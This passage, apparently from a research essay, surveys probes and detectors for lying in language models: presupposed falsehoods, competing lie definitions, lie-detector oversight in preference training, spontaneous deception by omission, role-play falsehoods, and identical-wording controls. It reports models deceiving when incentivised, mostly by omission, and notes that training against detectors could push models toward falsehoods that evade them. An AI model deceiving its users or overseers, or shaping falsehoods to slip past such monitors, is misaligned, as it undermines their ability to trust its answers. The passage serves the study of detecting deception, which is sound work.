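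Berger also proposes a different kind of probe that would compare what the model represents as true with what it represents the listener as believing. For the predator answer, the model would represent that hippos eat plants and that the user will think they eat meat. The probe wouldn't depend on whether the false belief came from an assertion, a presupposition or an implicature. It would need to read both representations reliably, and it is already difficult to read what the model represents as true.

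### Would a truth probe catch a presupposed falsehood?

Berger's published examples mislead by implicature or by changing the subject, so these results do not show how the probes would respond to a presupposed falsehood.

There is some reason to expect lie detectors to do better on presupposed falsehoods. When Bronston talked about his company's account, everything his sentence expressed was true, and only the examiner's inference was false. A presupposed falsehood is part of what the sentence itself conveys. "Few visitors know that the hippopotamus is a carnivore" contains the falsehood word for word, at the end of the sentence, where researchers usually apply truth probes. If the model represents "the hippopotamus is a carnivore" as false at that point, the probe may flag the whole sentence.

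But this would work because the false words are present, not because the speaker presupposes them. "Few visitors believe that the hippopotamus is a carnivore" ends with the same words, but it is harmless and probably true. A probe that responded to those words would flag both sentences, while one that responded only to the main clause would flag neither, since a model may well accept that few visitors know such a thing. In the earlier example of a backup that "resumed" after running all night, no separate words state the false presupposition that it had been interrupted.

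Berger's design could test this with a few additions. Each of the 97 questions would have three answers: one that presupposes the falsehood with "know", one that only mentions it with "believe", and one that presupposes the truth, as in "Few visitors know that the hippopotamus is a herbivore." A useful probe would flag only the first. The results would still need checking with triggers such as "stop" and "again", which can presuppose a falsehood without a clause that spells it out.

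### What recent detectors count as a lie

The dispute between Stokke and Viebahn becomes a practical matter when someone has to label training data. *Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, gives one of the more precise definitions. *Telling FIBS* calls its target a knowing falsehood. A reply contains one if its set of asserted statements includes at least one statement s that the model believes to be false, given the preceding context C:

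there is an s in S such that Bel(not-s | C).

The definition allows three kinds of evidence for a belief. The context may clearly establish the belief, the model may state it when given no reason to say otherwise, or the model's training may have required it. Misleading but true statements are explicitly out of scope.

The label for a question like Harry's depends on what goes into S. On Stokke's view, S is empty because a question asserts nothing, while on Viebahn's view, S contains "John owns a Mercedes" and the question is a knowing falsehood. The definition doesn't specify which view to follow, and the people or models that label the data may decide differently from case to case.

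Another common definition comes from the benchmark Liars' Bench, which counts a model as lying when it generates a statement it believes to be false. The research group EleutherAI, which took part in a July 2026 lie-detection contest based on this definition, objects that the definition leaves out the intention to deceive. One example labelled as a lie would not leave any reader with a false belief, because the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey and announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise before placing Ankara in Luxembourg.

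EleutherAI's own detector has a broader target. A separate language model first rewrites the reply as a list of factual statements, then judges the reply deceptive if any of them is false and confidently stated, or if the reply is misleading. This could catch a presupposed falsehood if the list included it, but EleutherAI doesn't mention presuppositions when describing the rewriting step.

What a detector leaves out matters more when developers use it in training. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes to decide which of a model's answers an expensive, reliable reviewer should check. A cheap reviewer, whom plausible lies can fool, handled the rest. In the simulation, an undetected lie had a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the labels favoured a lie with reward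 r over a truthful answer was

eʳ / (eʳ + e¹).

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion.

The lies in that experiment contradicted facts in the system prompt. If a detector caught those lies but missed presupposed falsehoods, and the cheap reviewer rated answers with presupposed falsehoods as highly as undetected lies, training would push the model from stating falsehoods towards presupposing them. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to find out what a detector misses before using it to choose training data.

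### Omission and uninstructed deception

EleutherAI lists omission and distorted reporting among the forms of deception that current benchmarks mostly miss. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares omission with fabrication. One set of prompts gave Llama 3.1 70B instructions to be honest or deceptive, while the other gave it only an incentive to deceive.

Without instructions, the model mostly deceived by leaving things out. A judge model scored its replies from 0 to 100, and they averaged 49.7 for omission on prompts meant to encourage omission, and 6.2 for fabrication on prompts meant to encourage fabrication. One set of prompts may have encouraged deception more strongly than the other, and the judge sometimes counted a reply as an omission just because it didn't repeat every detail. Still, if models generally deceive more by omission than by fabrication,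 a detector of false statements would miss most of their deception.

Luikham trained classifiers to label replies as honest, fabricated or misleading by omission, and tested the classifiers within each setting and across settings. The table shows the share of each kind of reply that they labelled correctly.

| Trained on → tested on | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
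| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 16% | 39% | nearly 100% |

The result in the first row is probably too good to be informative. The instructed examples were labeled according to the instruction, so a classifier could succeed by detecting traces of the instruction in the hidden states. The last row supports this explanation, because the same classifiers failed when there was no instruction to detect. Simpler classifiers that separated only honest from deceptive replies did better. The best of them, trained on instructed examples and tested on spontaneous ones, had a balanced accuracy of 89%, which is the average of its accuracy on honest replies and its accuracy on deceptive ones.

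Instructed and spontaneous deception do have something in common. At one layer, their directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where unrelated directions would be near 0.01. When Luikham subtracted the direction for instructed fabrication, 97% of the replies that had contained spontaneous fabrication became honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. These percentages are imprecise because few replies had contained spontaneous fabrication.

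Unlike a reply that presupposes a falsehood, a reply that omits a drug's side effect need not convey any false proposition. A probe that succeeded on presupposed falsehoods could therefore still fail on omissions, and Luikham's classifiers for omission provide little evidence about whether a probe would detect a presupposed falsehood.

### Role-play

An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, because the actor doesn't assert it. But when a chatbot plays a character, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its normal assistant self. The paper does this for safety reasons, since users see the same false content either way. Under this definition, the detector targets the content of a reply, whether or not the model is asserting it.

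The dataset contains 8,916 replies from three models, half written as the normal assistant and half as 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, the true and false replies both followed the character's prompt. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

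| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

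The last column comes from a test in which the true answer always broke an instruction. For example, a prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". A score near zero means the probe consistently rated the wrong answer as more truthful, so it was tracking whether the answer obeyed the instruction. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, whose training data included cases where the instructions required a false answer. Its perfect score on this test is therefore unsurprising, but its result on the characters' replies is good evidence that the extra data helped.

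Some of these replies also put the falsehood in an embedded clause. The example for the conspiracy theorist begins, "It's obvious that the government faked the Moon landing". The claim that the landing was faked is probably still the main point of that sentence. The data set's labels record only whether each reply is true. Sorting the replies by how they convey the falsehood would be a simple first check on whether probes do worse when the falsehood isn't in the main clause.

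### When a lie and an honest answer have the same words

A lie detector can also pick up on wording rather than lying. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a part of Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply was such a denial detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using hidden states.

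They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all had the same text, "I do not know the answer." Directions based on deceptive and honest characters separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions could. A direction based on whether the model knew the answer separated them in two of the four models tested, with a third borderline. Even so, when the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they evaluated on the wider benchmark caught half of the lies in any model.

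Using identical words for lies and honest answers doesn't rule out every shortcut either. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same denial of knowledge. Gemma 3 27B could reliably answer half of them, so the denial was a lie for those questions. Other language models given only the conversation separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.66–0.76, apparently by judging how hard each question would be for them to answer.

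A test of presupposed lies needs the same kind of control, because "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" is a sincere question if the speaker thinks John does. A researcher could have a model ask this question in two conversations, one where the context says that John owns a Mercedes and one where it says that he owns only a Volvo. A probe that flagged the question only in the second conversation would be responding to the conflict between the presupposition and the context. Repeating the test with the statement "John owns a Mercedes" in place of the question would show whether the probe detects that conflict as well when the falsehood is presupposed as when it is asserted.
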